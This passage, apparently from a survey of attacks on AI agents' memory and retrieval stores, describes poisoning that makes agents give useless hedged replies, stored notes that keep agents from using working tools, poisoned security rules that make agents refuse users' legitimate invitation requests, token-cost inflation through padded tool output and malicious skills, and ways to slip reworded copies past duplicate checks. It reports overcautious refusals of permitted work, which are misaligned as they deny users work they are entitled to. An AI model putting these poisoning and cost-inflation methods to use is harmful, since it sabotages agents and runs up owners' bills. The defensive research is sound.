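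The paper counts a refusal as a failure for the attacker, which makes DEJA look far ahead. For availability, a refusal is as much of a loss as an empty reply, so the two should be added together. By that total, the simple order did slightly more damage than DEJA on HotpotQA with Llama-2 7B (95% against 94%) and clearly more with Mistral (98% against 87%). DEJA did more damage on the other two question sets, but its main difference is that its damage is harder to see.

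Newer small models failed somewhat less often. Soft failure rates ranged from 79% to 100% on Llama-3 8B, from 44% to 75% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 41% to 77% on Qwen3 4B. Documents written against Llama-2 7B also worked on proprietary models, causing soft failures for 67% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The attack transferred much better than jamming did, presumably because the text misleads the model through its meaning rather than through an odd sequence of tokens. None of the tests used a frontier model from 2026.

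#### Why refusal counts miss it

Zhang and colleagues ran a standard refusal classifier on the replies and found almost no refusals. The classifier comes from JailbreakBench, a benchmark for whether models comply with harmful requests, so a reply that discusses a film's possible locations looks like compliance. It also missed many replies that the usefulness score counted as refusals, which made up as much as 14% on HotpotQA, apparently because it didn't treat reporting too little information as refusing.

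Scoring usefulness catches these replies but relies on a model's judgement, and here the same model guided the attack and graded the results. Two checks suggest that this didn't distort the results much. Four graduate students rated 50 replies from each set of questions and found soft failures in 92% to 97%, compared with 90% to 96% for the model. On Natural Questions, the rate ranged from 81% to 91% across four different judging models.

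An operator would also have to know which questions the system should be able to answer. Sources sometimes conflict, and a careful reply should then say so. Because such replies can be legitimate, users may blame an unhelpful one on a gap in the collection. An operator could send the system a fixed set of questions with known answers every day and score the replies for usefulness, but this would reveal only attacks on those questions.

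#### Defences that turn empty replies into refusals

The measures that worked against jamming did little here. Rewording the question lowered soft failures only from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions, and from 85% to 84% on HotpotQA. Retrieving ten documents instead of four didn't help any of the three models tested. Perplexity was nearly useless for detecting the planted documents on Natural Questions, and on FiQA those documents read more naturally than the genuine ones.

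Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that check evidence or answers. Self-RAG uses a model trained to judge what it retrieves, Chain-of-Verification has the model ask further questions to check its draft, and citation checking compares the reply with its sources. Each cell lists soft failures first, then refusals.

| Defence | Natural Questions | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% + 0% | 95% + 0% | 82% + 4% |
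| Self-RAG | 67% + 9% | 68% + 24% | 60% + 25% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 62% + 1% | 77% + 0% | 57% + 8% |
| Citation checking | 86% + 0% | 93% + 0% | 82% + 5% |

Self-RAG restored few answers on FiQA and HotpotQA. It mostly replaced empty replies with refusals, which at least make the problem visible. Chain-of-Verification restored more answers, but well over half of the replies were still useless. Citation checking failed because the hedging was faithful to its source, the planted document.

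DEJA has not been tested on an agent's memory. An agent that summarises what it reads might well keep the statement that sources disagree about a subject, since that is the document's main point, but it might drop the repeated question that helps the document get retrieved. Without the question, the share of planted documents retrieved on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 71%.

### A stored note that a tool doesn't work

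A false memory entry can also stop an agent from using a working tool. Suppose the office assistant has a note saying that the calendar tool is disabled. When somebody asks for a meeting, the assistant finds the note and replies that it can't book meetings, without trying the tool. The note may last indefinitely, because the assistant never makes the call that would prove it wrong.

An agent can store such an entry without an attacker. For example, during an hour-long outage, an assistant may write a note saying the calendar is unavailable, then still rely on that note once the calendar is back. *MemSecBench* has a category for errors in which an agent applies a remembered statement after it has stopped being true.

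*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists two ways a false record could keep an agent from using a working tool or function. In the first, an attacker plants a note saying that a tool is out of date and naming a replacement, which may be malicious. In the second, an attacker alters the record of which functions a system has switched off after a fault, so agents keep working without them long after the fault has ended. The paper's catalogue of threats came from threat modelling with generative AI and an expert's review, and it reports no experiment on either attack. No published study appears to have measured how often false records have this effect.

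Two papers give evidence for parts of the mechanism. *MemMorph* (2026) plants records to make an agent choose a risky tool, the reverse of keeping it away from a safe one. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that genuine lessons from past failures can lower an agent's performance if they stay in its context when the failure is absent. The Sentry system shows the agent a lesson only after detecting a matching failure, and saves a new lesson only if the agent recovered. With that design, a note about a broken calendar would not stop the agent from trying the calendar.

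#### A security rule that blocks ordinary requests

The closest measured case, which concerns permission to act, is Noor and Jiang's (2026) attack on SED (Self-Evolving Defense) in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. SED learns security rules from attacks. After each task, a model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If the agent did, a model writes a rule against that action, and SED stores the rule for later tasks.

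The researchers hid an instruction in content from a simulated Slack workspace, telling the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent followed it, and SED correctly flagged this as harmful. But SED often wrote a rule against membership changes in general, when the rule should have covered requests from untrusted content. The agent then refused when its own user asked it to invite or add someone.

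With Nemotron, an open 30-billion-parameter model, the agent completed all 50 legitimate invitation and membership tasks before the attack and 18 afterwards. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52%. The agent did no worse on tasks unrelated to membership, and SED still blocked all 60 attempts at the original attack. One poisoned episode was enough to cause the drop, and adding more did not make it worse. With gpt-oss-120b, success fell to 44% on tasks the model could otherwise do reliably.

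The attack fails if the agent ignores the hidden instruction, because SED then has nothing to learn from. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each ignored it in all 16 trials, so better resistance to injected instructions blocks this attack. The underlying problem remains, because SED's judge sometimes marked legitimate actions as harmful with no attacker present. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened.

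Ordinary use weakened the rule but did not delete it. The success rate recovered to about 60% to 65% as harmless tasks accumulated, but requests to add several people at once kept failing. Two changes to how SED writes rules helped more than ordinary use did. One gives the model that writes the rule a similar but legitimate request for comparison. The other tests each new rule on eight invented legitimate requests and narrows the rule if it blocks them.

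| Agent | Poisoned | With a legitimate example | With the test on invented requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 52% | 82% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Some refusals remained even when the rule was worded correctly, because the agent applied it too cautiously. Similarly, a false note about a tool might still cause refusals if someone corrected it to say that the tool "was unreliable last month".

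*OEP* (2026) gets similar rules into agents that learn from their own work. The attack gives an agent unusual cases in which a method is right, and the agent saves the method as a general rule. It succeeded more than half the time with GPT-4o. Every input is correct, so checking facts before storage would not stop the attack.

### Reach, visibility and removal

The four kinds of text differ in how much they disable and how soon anyone would notice. The last row is based on reasoning and the SED results, because nobody has tested the tool note itself.

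| Planted text | Reach | What the user sees | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance notice in ChatGPT | Every chat | The same notice each time | Delete one saved memory |
| Blocker document | One question, mostly in its exact wording | An ordinary refusal | Find and delete one document, which is visibly gibberish if optimised |
| DEJA document | One question and its rewordings, perhaps a few related ones | A cautious, well-written reply | Find and delete one document that reads normally |
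| False note about a tool | Every task that needs the tool, in every session where the agent reads the note | A plausible explanation, or a slower workaround | Correct the note, along with any summaries or rules based on it |

Rehberger's attack has the widest reach but would probably be the shortest-lived, since a user who gets the same notice twice has reason to look for the cause. A DEJA document could remain for months because few people would ask the affected question, and those who did would get a reasonable-sounding reply. To disable a whole store with DEJA, an attacker would need roughly one document per question.

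A false note that a tool doesn't work can affect many tasks and is hard to notice, and it is probably the most serious of the four for an agent that works unattended. It is also the easiest to disprove, because it takes only one successful call to the tool. If an agent gave such notes an expiry date, or retried the tool before relying on them, the downside would be at most a few failed calls.

Telling the agent it is wrong is not a reliable remedy for any stored entry. *From Storage to Steering* describes a relapse in which the agent accepts a correction during a conversation but later returns to the old behaviour because the planted entry is still in the store.

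## Stored text that makes every later step more expensive

An attack can leave all of an agent's answers correct but make each one cost the owner several times what it should. An attack that raises the victim's bill is called denial of wallet. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, trace the term to serverless computing, where customers pay a provider for each use of its machines. In the version they study, the attacker controls what one of the agent's tools returns, and the agent's software keeps sending that text back to the model.

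### Paying for the same text on every call

Because a model retains nothing between calls, the software sends the whole conversation again each time, including every tool result. Some providers store the conversation for the customer, but this doesn't lower the price. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that each time a new call continues a chain of responses, it charges for all the earlier input tokens in the chain.

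Let *P* be the number of tokens in the initial prompt and *T* the average number that each tool result adds. The first call reads *P* tokens, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and so on. Over *N* calls, the total input is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[P + (n-1)\,T\big] = NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

This leaves out the model's own replies, which also lengthen the history. The table uses a 2,000-token prompt.

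| Average tool output | Total input, 20 calls | Total input, 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 135,000 | 470,000 |
| 5,000 tokens | 990,000 | 3,980,000 |

An attacker can increase the total number of tokens the model processes by making tool outputs longer or by causing more calls. Once tool output makes up most of the input, doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total. Even a single long output can add many tokens if it comes early. In a 20-call session, an extra 5,000 tokens in the first tool result go through the model on 19 later calls, which adds 95,000 tokens.

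Zhang and colleagues checked this on GPT-5.5 by adding 400 tokens of padding to a search tool's results, in a task that took four calls to the model. Padding only the first result lengthened the second, third and fourth inputs by 404, 407 and 404 tokens. Padding every result lengthened them by 404, 812 and 1,214. The agent finished the task in all eight sessions, although two had unreliable token counts.

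### How much the bill grew

The main experiment had 243 sessions across six model families. In the attack sessions, the tool returned padding along with a reason to fetch more results. A session's total input was as much as 14,293 times the input to its first call.

That figure overstates the attack's effect, because agents also reread their history in harmless sessions. The two 20-call examples above have ratios of 68 and 495. The table gives median ratios for harmless sessions and for two of the attacks.

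| Model | Harmless | Steady padding | Padding that starts small and grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 | 2,428 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 4,337 | 2,394 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55 | 3,600 | 3,007 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 834 | 485 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 107 | 302 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 40 | 113 |

With Llama, steady padding had no effect because the agent always stopped within two turns. Padding that started small kept the agent running longer. Across models and attacks, sessions with more turns generally had higher ratios.

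The median attack session cost $0.72 and the most expensive cost $3.40, compared with $0.014 and $0.025 for harmless sessions. But the harmless sessions had a different task, and only nine of them had a listed price. A better-matched test used sessions with four tool calls, too few for the quadratic term to grow much. Steady padding raised the cost of these sessions by only 25% to 31% after cache discounts, and the slower attack didn't raise it at all.

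### What caching changes

Providers discount text they have processed recently. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation lists writing text to a five-minute cache at 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most models and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.2. The next table reprices the 20-call example, counting each discounted token as a fraction of a full-price one.

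| Pricing | 500-token outputs | 5,000-token outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 135,000 | 990,000 | 7.3 |
| Cache reads at 0.1 times | 26,725 | 210,550 | 7.9 |
| Cache reads at 0.025 times | 17,463 | 143,575 | 8.2 |

Caching cuts both bills by about 80% or more but slightly raises the attack's multiplier, because the long tool outputs are a larger share of what the agent must write to the cache. The quadratic term remains, with a smaller coefficient. Rereading tool results starts to cost more than writing them at about 27 calls with the 0.1 rate and about 102 calls with the 0.025 rate. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% on long agent tasks with models from three providers, so the savings in this example are at the high end of that range.

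The discount applies only while the beginning of the input stays the same. Anthropic's cache covers tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then messages, and a change to one part invalidates everything after it. If an agent's notes sit in the system prompt and the software reloads them after each edit, a planted instruction to update the notes at every step would cause the whole conversation to be billed at the write price each time. In the example with 5,000-token outputs, that comes to about 1.24 million full-price tokens, more than with no caching. This follows from the pricing rules, and none of the experiments here tested it.

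### Checks before the text goes back to the model

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for an agent's software to handle old tool results: keep them whole, delete them, or use fixed rules to replace them with short summaries of facts. On tasks where later results repeated the important facts, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On 12 tasks that needed the earlier results, agents succeeded at only 2 when those results were deleted and at 10 or 11, depending on the provider, when they were summarized.

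The researchers also put four limits on the agent, which the software checks before each new call. These are the moderate settings:

| What the software limits | When it stops the session |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | Above 20,000 in a turn or 50,000 in a session |
| Growth between calls | Above 10,000 tokens, or above 2,000 if that is also more than three times the first prompt |
| Tool use | Above 5 turns in a row, 3 calls in a turn or 15 calls in all |
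| Spending | Above $0.10 |

The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed, and the growth check nearly always triggered first. That check wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. The recorded attacks were not written to evade these limits, but the researchers also built sequences that stayed below the growth threshold. The other limits stopped those at a cost of at most about $0.105.

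The cap on consecutive tool turns was much less practical, because it interrupted all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps. After the researchers changed it to consider whether the history was growing, it interrupted none of them.

Controls like these are uncommon. Zhang and colleagues found some form of limit in 17 of 95 public code repositories for tool servers and their connections, and only one of those 17 capped cost. The maintainers of one widely used toolkit replied that the agent's software, not their toolkit, should limit what goes back to the model.

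### Searched stores and files that load every time

The padding in those experiments disappeared when the session ended, but text in long-term memory can add to the cost of every later session. How much it adds depends on the kind of store.

A searched store that returns *k* entries of at most *L* tokens adds at most *kL* tokens to a query, however many entries the attacker plants. Flooding the store with short entries therefore doesn't raise the bill, but planting long ones does. With *k* = 10, each search adds 500 tokens if the entries are 50 tokens long and 5,000 if they are 500 tokens long. If the agent searches between calls and keeps the results in the conversation, these totals are the two values of *T* in the earlier example, and a 20-call session again grows from 135,000 tokens to 990,000.

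A cap on the length of each entry, one of the write controls in the next section, therefore limits how much text a searched store can add to each step. It doesn't do the same for a notes file, which the agent loads in full. An attacker can keep adding lines to the file, so it needs a cap on its total size.

According to OpenClaw's *Context* documentation, the software by default truncates each file it loads at 12,000 characters and caps the total at 60,000, or about 15,000 tokens. In the documentation's example, the files take up 23,901 characters, so an attacker who filled the remaining space would add about 9,000 tokens to each call. Over 20 calls, that would cost $1.44 at Claude Fable 5.2's full price and about $0.12 with caching, which is a nuisance unless the agent runs a great many sessions.

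OpenClaw has used both designs at once. According to a March 2026 copy of its *system prompt* documentation, MEMORY.md loads on every turn and can cause unexpectedly high usage as it grows, while daily notes load only when the agent looks them up.

An agent acts on what it reads, so the full cost of a file depends on more than its length. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared four coding agents with and without a file of project instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in a study of this kind, the files raised costs by roughly 20% without improving success, and notes that the cost includes more than the file's own tokens. A short, useful command can lower the total cost by preventing failed attempts. By the same logic, a short planted instruction could cost far more than its length suggests if it gives the agent extra work.

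### A skill that makes work

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack of this kind on OpenClaw. They used a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that a user installs to teach the agent a procedure. The skill stays on disk, so it can affect any later session in which the agent chooses it.

Their skill fetched ordinary data such as news headlines, but its instructions described a verification that the provider required first. At each stage of the verification, the agent had to send a script every whole number from 1 to a fixed limit. If the list was malformed, the agent had to send it again. After the last stage, the script returned the correct data, so the user's request normally succeeded. The researchers compared the skill with ordinary requests on three models.

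| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | 50 numbers, 2 stages | 1,000 numbers, 3 stages | 2,000 numbers, 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 4.3× | 6.9× | 16.4× |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 2.8× | 2.7× | 2.9× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 4.2× | 3.8× | 5.1×, without the expected result |

In the longest version, the cost per request reached $0.29 on Gemini, $0.02 on DeepSeek and $1.01 on Claude. These are upper bounds, because Dong and colleagues left out cache discounts. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input multiplier stays at 16.4 on Gemini but falls to about 2.3 on DeepSeek and 3.1 on Claude. An earlier version of the paper reported 6 to 7 times, which other work still cites.

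The long lists were meant to make the agents produce a lot of output, which costs more than input, but the agents learned to generate the lists with short programs. Gemini wrote only 1,273 tokens in the longest version. Most of the extra usage came from rereading the conversation at each additional step, as in the formula. Dong and colleagues then changed one number in the list at every stage so that the agent could not reuse an old list. This increased usage further, though DeepSeek adapted its program to the changing number.

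The paper describes OpenClaw as putting every enabled skill's full instructions into every call. According to OpenClaw's documentation, however, the model by default receives only a list of skill names, descriptions and locations, and reads the full instructions when it needs them. Anthropic describes the same arrangement for Claude Code. If skills load this way, an unused skill adds little text to each call, and the attack depends on the agent choosing to use the skill.

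Dong and colleagues installed the skill themselves, so they didn't test whether an outsider could get an agent to save one. They list one possible route, in which injected text makes the agent create and install the skill. Planting the same false verification step in a notes file might also work, but this is untested too. An attacker doesn't strictly need stored instructions, since Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times through chains of tool calls alone.

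### One budget for each subtask

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) takes control of spending away from the agent. A trusted host program starts with a fixed plan that divides the task into subtasks. The agent decides how to do each one but can't add any. Even if the agent or a tool reports that a subtask is finished, the host counts it as finished only after checking the result in the business's own records, such as the status of an order.

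Each subtask gets a token budget once:

$$B = \big\lceil 1.02 \times \max(\hat{Y},\, q_1) \big\rceil$$

Here *Ŷ* is the estimate, based on earlier runs, of what a demanding but harmless subtask in the same domain needs. The term *q*₁ is the most that the first request could use, counting its input and the longest reply allowed. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask does not give it a second budget.

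Every call to a model or tool goes through a gateway. Before a model call, the gateway reserves the most the call could cost. Afterwards, it charges for what the call used and returns the rest to the budget. If the budget can't cover the next request, the gateway doesn't send it.

A subtask that runs out of tokens may draw on a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the token limit for the whole run. All subtasks share this pool, which is never refilled, and they get at most three recovery attempts in total. Before each attempt, the host builds a fresh context from verified records and leaves out text that it has isolated as suspect.

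The host also clears the conversation after each finished subtask and passes on only a short list of facts, which reduces the quadratic term. Splitting the 20-call example into four subtasks of five calls cuts the multiplier on *T* from 190 to 40. With 5,000-token outputs, the total falls from 990,000 tokens to 240,000, plus the facts passed on.

#### Results with and without an attacker

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer-service and similar tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The comparison agent had the same plan but no budgets, gateway or recovery. On ordinary tasks, both agents succeeded 76% of the time with Qwen3.8-Flash, and their token use differed by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the protected agent succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 83% for the other agent, and used 1.4% fewer tokens. Success rates in individual domains rose by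 as much as 10 points or fell by as much as 5, but some domains had only 20 tasks.

The next table gives the Qwen results for the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task, unprotected | Tokens per task, protected | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four blocks of 128 KiB added to later requests | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One tool output with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
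| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The budgets worked best against a single enormous tool output. DeepSeek showed the same pattern. Its token usage fell from about 720,000 to 186,000, but its success rate dropped more than Qwen's.

The first attack is meant to represent persistent text but tests persistence only weakly. At about four characters per token, four blocks contain roughly 131,000 tokens. The unprotected agent's usage rose only about 95,000 tokens above its clean level, so on average the model can't have reread the blocks many times. Some tasks may have ended early or received fewer than four blocks. By contrast, the padded tool output added more than five times its own length to token usage. Neither attack wrote to a store that lasts beyond the task.

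#### What the host has to be able to trust

These results assume that the attacker controls only outside content, such as documents, database records, tool outputs and error messages. The host, the gateway and the token counts must be trustworthy, and the agent must have no way to reach a model or tool except through the gateway. Someone must also write the plan in advance, and reliable records must show when each step is complete. These conditions suit a refund desk better than an assistant that gets unpredictable requests and whose only record of past work may be the memory under attack.

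### When the budget becomes the target

A hard token budget limits the bill, but it also lets an attacker stop the task before it finishes. For example, the 20-call task with 500-token outputs needs 135,000 tokens, well within a budget of 300,000. If an attacker raises the outputs to 5,000 tokens, the agent can make only 11 calls within that budget. The owner pays for more than twice the normal amount of input, and the task is left unfinished.

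With Qwen, the protected agent used 23% fewer tokens under the strongest version of the first attack, but it finished 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% for the unprotected agent. The protected agent would have done much worse without the recovery pool. The table shows its success rate with and without the pool, averaged over all strengths of each attack.

| Attack | With recovery | Without recovery |
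|---|---|---|
| Blocks added to later requests | 58% | 21% |
| Padded tool output | 64% | 23% |
| False timeouts | 55% | 31% |

The runs used less than 40% of the recovery pool on average, so a modest reserve was enough to recover many tasks. This probably worked because each attempt began with a clean context instead of making more calls with the bloated one.

Tight spending limits can stop legitimate work even without an attacker. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a fixed limit of $0.10 stopped 9 of 24 legitimate tasks, each after it had reached nine of its ten milestones. A schedule that released up to $0.16 as the software verified progress stopped none, and the agent completed 22 tasks instead of 13. The larger allowance alone may explain the improvement. The fixed limit saved only about a cent per session on average.

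*Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overspent, similarly distinguishes limiting the damage from stopping the attack. Its budget mechanism caps a program's spending whatever the cause, but crafted inputs can still distort the estimate of what a call will cost.

Losses from a planted memory entry can add up despite a per-task budget, because the budget resets with each task while the entry stays in the store. If the entry wastes $0.10 per task and the agent runs 1,000 tasks a day, the owner loses $100 a day without any task exceeding its limit. A daily cap would limit the loss, but the extra spending could then use up the day's allowance by midday and leave the agent idle until the next morning.

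## Limits on what may be written: quotas, length caps and source checks

Besides limiting the damage a planted entry can do, software can check each entry before saving it: who wrote it, how much that source has written recently, how long it is, and whether the store already holds something similar. Afterwards, it can limit how much space each source takes up and how long entries are kept. None of this requires judging whether an entry is true.

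### Which sources may write

Lin and colleagues' first requirement for governing memory is write authorization, which means the system should trace every entry to an authenticated source and check that source's permission before saving it. In the office assistant, staff might be allowed to add entries while incoming email is not. That would completely stop a flood from an outsider, along with any false or overlong entries sent by email, but it would not stop a hostile member of staff.

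The rule is hard to apply because the agent does most of the writing. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes agents that process an attacker's text and the user's request in one shared context without separating them. Whatever the agent saves then appears to come from the agent. The same study found that when an agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill, it saves the steps without inspection, including any that an attacker introduced. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns against checking entries only at a system's public interface. Tool outputs, messages between agents and entries the system creates when it consolidates its memory all bypass that check.

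A user's approval can also let hostile text in. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, describes an example in its blog post *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). Researchers at Cisco got text into Claude Code's persistent memory through a routine task. A developer copied a code repository, Claude Code suggested installing the missing packages, and the developer agreed. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, which gave planted text less authority but did not change who could plant it.

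Some designs let any source propose an entry but don't save it immediately. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a design that keeps untrusted text in a separate area, and the agent's software promotes it to trusted memory only as structured entries with little authority. A field that holds one value, such as "backup day", can't be flooded, although an attacker might still change the value. The paper notes that structured fields can express less than free text.

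AWS recommends blocking clearly harmful input and queuing ambiguous input for human review. An attacker can flood that queue too. Reviewing 190 ambiguous entries a day, at one minute each, would take a person more than three hours.

### Write controls tested on an email assistant

In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) measured the protection and drawbacks of three write controls. They tested a data theft attack, not flooding. A hostile email plants an instruction in the memory of a simulated email assistant. The instruction stays inactive until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health, and then makes the agent forward the user's message to the attacker.

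The first control saves only what the user typed, not the agent's replies or anything it read. The second stops saving for the rest of a session once the agent uses a tool that reads untrusted content, here the inbox. The third limits each entry to 80 characters.

Das and colleagues tested four kinds of memory: a list of facts that is always loaded in full, Mem0, a searchable history split into chunks, and a context window that keeps only the most recent conversation. An automated search rewrote the hostile email to suit each memory and defence. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the sensitive subject came up after 100 harmless sessions. Each cell shows how often the theft succeeded, then the agent's average success rate across seven kinds of ordinary task.

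| What the agent saves | List of facts | Mem0 | Searchable history | Recent conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 85%, 74% | 80%, 94% | 85%, 99% | 100%, 86% |
| Only what the user typed | – | 10%, 76% | 5%, 89% | 5%, 75% |
| Nothing after contact with untrusted content | 0%, 54% | 5%, 66% | 5%, 71% | 0%, 57% |
| At most 80 characters per entry | 85%, 59% | 20%, 79% | 30%, 89% | – |

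With GPT-5-mini, the first two controls reduced theft to zero wherever the researchers applied them, but lowered usefulness by 11 to 27 points. Under the 80-character limit, theft succeeded in 15% of runs against the searchable history and in none against the other two memories. Each theft figure covers only 60 runs. With no defence, reordering the harmless sessions changed the results a great deal, so a difference such as 20% versus 30% means little.

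Some tasks stopped working altogether, which the averages don't show. With the second control, task success with the searchable history fell from 99% to 71% because two of the seven kinds of task failed every time. Both required the agent to remember something from a session in which it had read email. With the list of facts, the command to save an entry silently did nothing after the agent opened the inbox. A user who asked the assistant to check email and then told it about a new backup day might therefore not be warned that the new day hadn't been saved.

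When only the user's words were saved, the agent mostly lost its memory of its own suggestions. On the searchable history, recall of these suggestions fell from 95% to 25% with Gemini and from 100% to 0% with GPT-5-mini. Das and colleagues also report that this control improved two kinds of task by 42 points each with Gemini on Mem0. That is impossible if the average was 94% beforehand, because two kinds of task starting at 58% or lower would have kept the average at or below 88%.

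The first two controls should also keep out a flood that arrives by email, since the emailed text never reaches the store. Neither would stop a hostile user of a shared store, because the first control saves users' typed messages. The 80-character limit does not restrict the number of entries.

A fourth defence in the same study lets the agent save untrusted text but labels it, and any session that retrieves a labelled entry loses the ability to send email. This stopped every theft. However, an attacker whose entries turned up in most searches could use this rule to stop the assistant from sending email in most sessions, including those in which the user never opened the inbox. This follows from the policy's rules, but the researchers did not test it.

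### How often a source may write

An assistant that has to learn from email or serve many people can't shut outsiders out, but it can ration them. Suppose each account may write *q* entries a day and the attacker has *m* accounts. In a store that holds *C* entries, receives *u* useful ones a day and deletes the oldest first, each entry lasts

$$L = \frac{C}{u + mq} \text{ days}$$

The 1,000-entry store in the earlier example receives 10 useful entries a day, and an attacker who added 190 a day cut each entry's lifetime from 100 days to 5. If the system caps each account at 10 entries a day, an attacker with one account can only cut the lifetime to 1,000/20, or 50 days. But an attacker with 19 accounts can still write 190 entries a day and cut it to 5.

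A stricter cap means the attacker needs more accounts to do the same damage, and at one entry a day each, they would need 190. But that cap would also reject or delay nine of the ten useful facts a colleague sent in one day. People tend to write in bursts, for example when a project starts or they import old notes, so the cap has to allow for busy days.

Rate limits work best against attackers who try to write many entries quickly. The compromised agent in the OpenEvoShield experiment wrote at least 20 entries before doing anything else, and a limit of a few per hour would have stopped most of that burst. With a cap of 10 a day, a single account would need 100 days to write the 1,000 entries that could otherwise replace the whole store at once, but a patient attacker can still write at the permitted rate.

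No study appears to have measured how well quotas protect an agent's memory from flooding. The quota figures here are calculations that assume planted and useful entries arrive steadily and the agent saves all of them.

### How long an entry may be

A length cap mainly limits how many tokens a search of the memory store can add to each step. At about four characters per token, three published limits allow very different totals for a search that returns ten entries.

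| Source of the limit | Longest entry | Most that ten entries can add |
|---|---|---|
| *Trojan Hippo Bench* | 80 characters | 200 tokens |
| *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, sample code | 5,000 characters | 12,500 tokens |
| Vectorize, default setting | 200 KB | about 500,000 tokens |

The sample code in Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of OWASP guidance, limits each entry to 5,000 characters and the store to 100 entries. But it puts all the unexpired entries into the context instead of searching for the best matches. An attacker who filled the store could therefore add 500,000 characters, or roughly 125,000 tokens, to each call without exceeding either limit.

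Vectorize, which sells a memory system called Hindsight, says its cap counters several kinds of abuse, including floods that push legitimate memories out of search results. The cap can't stop a flood of short entries, but it limits how much arrives in a single write, which matters if the system splits long texts into chunks. With chunks of 512 characters, the size Das and colleagues used, one 200 KB item would make about 400 entries. In the earlier calculation, 400 independent texts almost always pushed a useful entry out of the top ten. Chunks of one document would resemble one another and probably do less harm, but the default cap still permits a small flood in one write.

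Software can reject, truncate or split text that exceeds the length cap. Rejecting the text protects the store best but loses all of its content. Truncating it keeps only the beginning. Splitting it gives the attacker more entries, each of which can take a place in the retrieval results, so a system that splits text should count every piece against the source's quota.

Short false entries fit under any practical length cap. For example, the false entry "The backup runs on Tuesday" has 26 characters, one fewer than the true version. The plain denials that did so much damage in Piehl and colleagues' experiments could be just as short.

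### Why reworded copies get past duplicate checks

The simplest duplicate check compares exact text, or a short fingerprint of it. It stops an attacker from storing the same entry 400 times, but changing one character defeats it. A better check compares embeddings and rejects a new entry if its cosine similarity with any stored entry exceeds a threshold θ.

Suppose that the useful entry has a cosine of *s* with some question. The attacker writes texts that each have a cosine of *c* with the question but are otherwise unrelated to one another. Any two of these texts then have a cosine of *c*². They outrank the useful entry if *c* is greater than *s*, and they pass the check against one another if *c*² is less than θ, so both conditions hold when

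$$s < c < \sqrt{\theta}$$

If *s* is 0.80 and θ is 0.95, any *c* between 0.80 and about 0.97 works. At *c* = 0.90, the planted texts score well above the useful entry, but their cosine with one another is 0.81, well below θ. Light rewording may leave the texts closer together than this, but an attacker can have a language model write about the same question from many angles and keep the versions that are far enough apart.

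To close the gap, the system would have to lower θ to *s*², or 0.64. It would then reject genuine entries as well. Two useful facts that each score a little above 0.80 for the same question, but otherwise have little in common, would count as duplicates, and the agent would have only one of them when it needed both to answer.

Corrections create a worse problem, because a correction usually looks a lot like the entry it corrects. "The backup runs on Thursday" and "The backup runs on Tuesday" differ by one word. If the duplicate check keeps the older of two similar entries, an attacker who writes first can block the true update. If it keeps the newer one, the attacker can replace a true entry with a false one. A duplicate check can therefore let an attacker block or delete entries when they could otherwise only add them.

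Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent should write real changes to memory and reject attacks. Existing memory benchmarks contain no attacks, so software that saves every input can score well on them even though it would also store every attack. Zhao and colleagues trained a memory manager on conversations that contain both real changes and attacks. They count an answer only if it is correct and the manager selected all the evidence needed for it, in its current form and free of planted text. This scoring would also be a good way to test a duplicate check, because it penalises both letting planted copies through and blocking true updates.

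### How much one source may fill

A system can limit how much each source keeps in the store, rather than how much it writes per day. Once a source reaches its limit, each new entry replaces one of its own old ones, so an attacker gains nothing by writing faster. The owner needs an exemption or a larger limit, since most useful entries may come from the owner.

The system can also reserve part of the store for the owner's entries, so that outsiders' entries can't evict them. If half of the 1,000 places are reserved, an owner who writes 10 entries a day keeps each one for at least 50 days, however many accounts the attacker opens. This protects only what the owner writes, so the flood can still evict useful facts that arrive by email and are stored in the other half.

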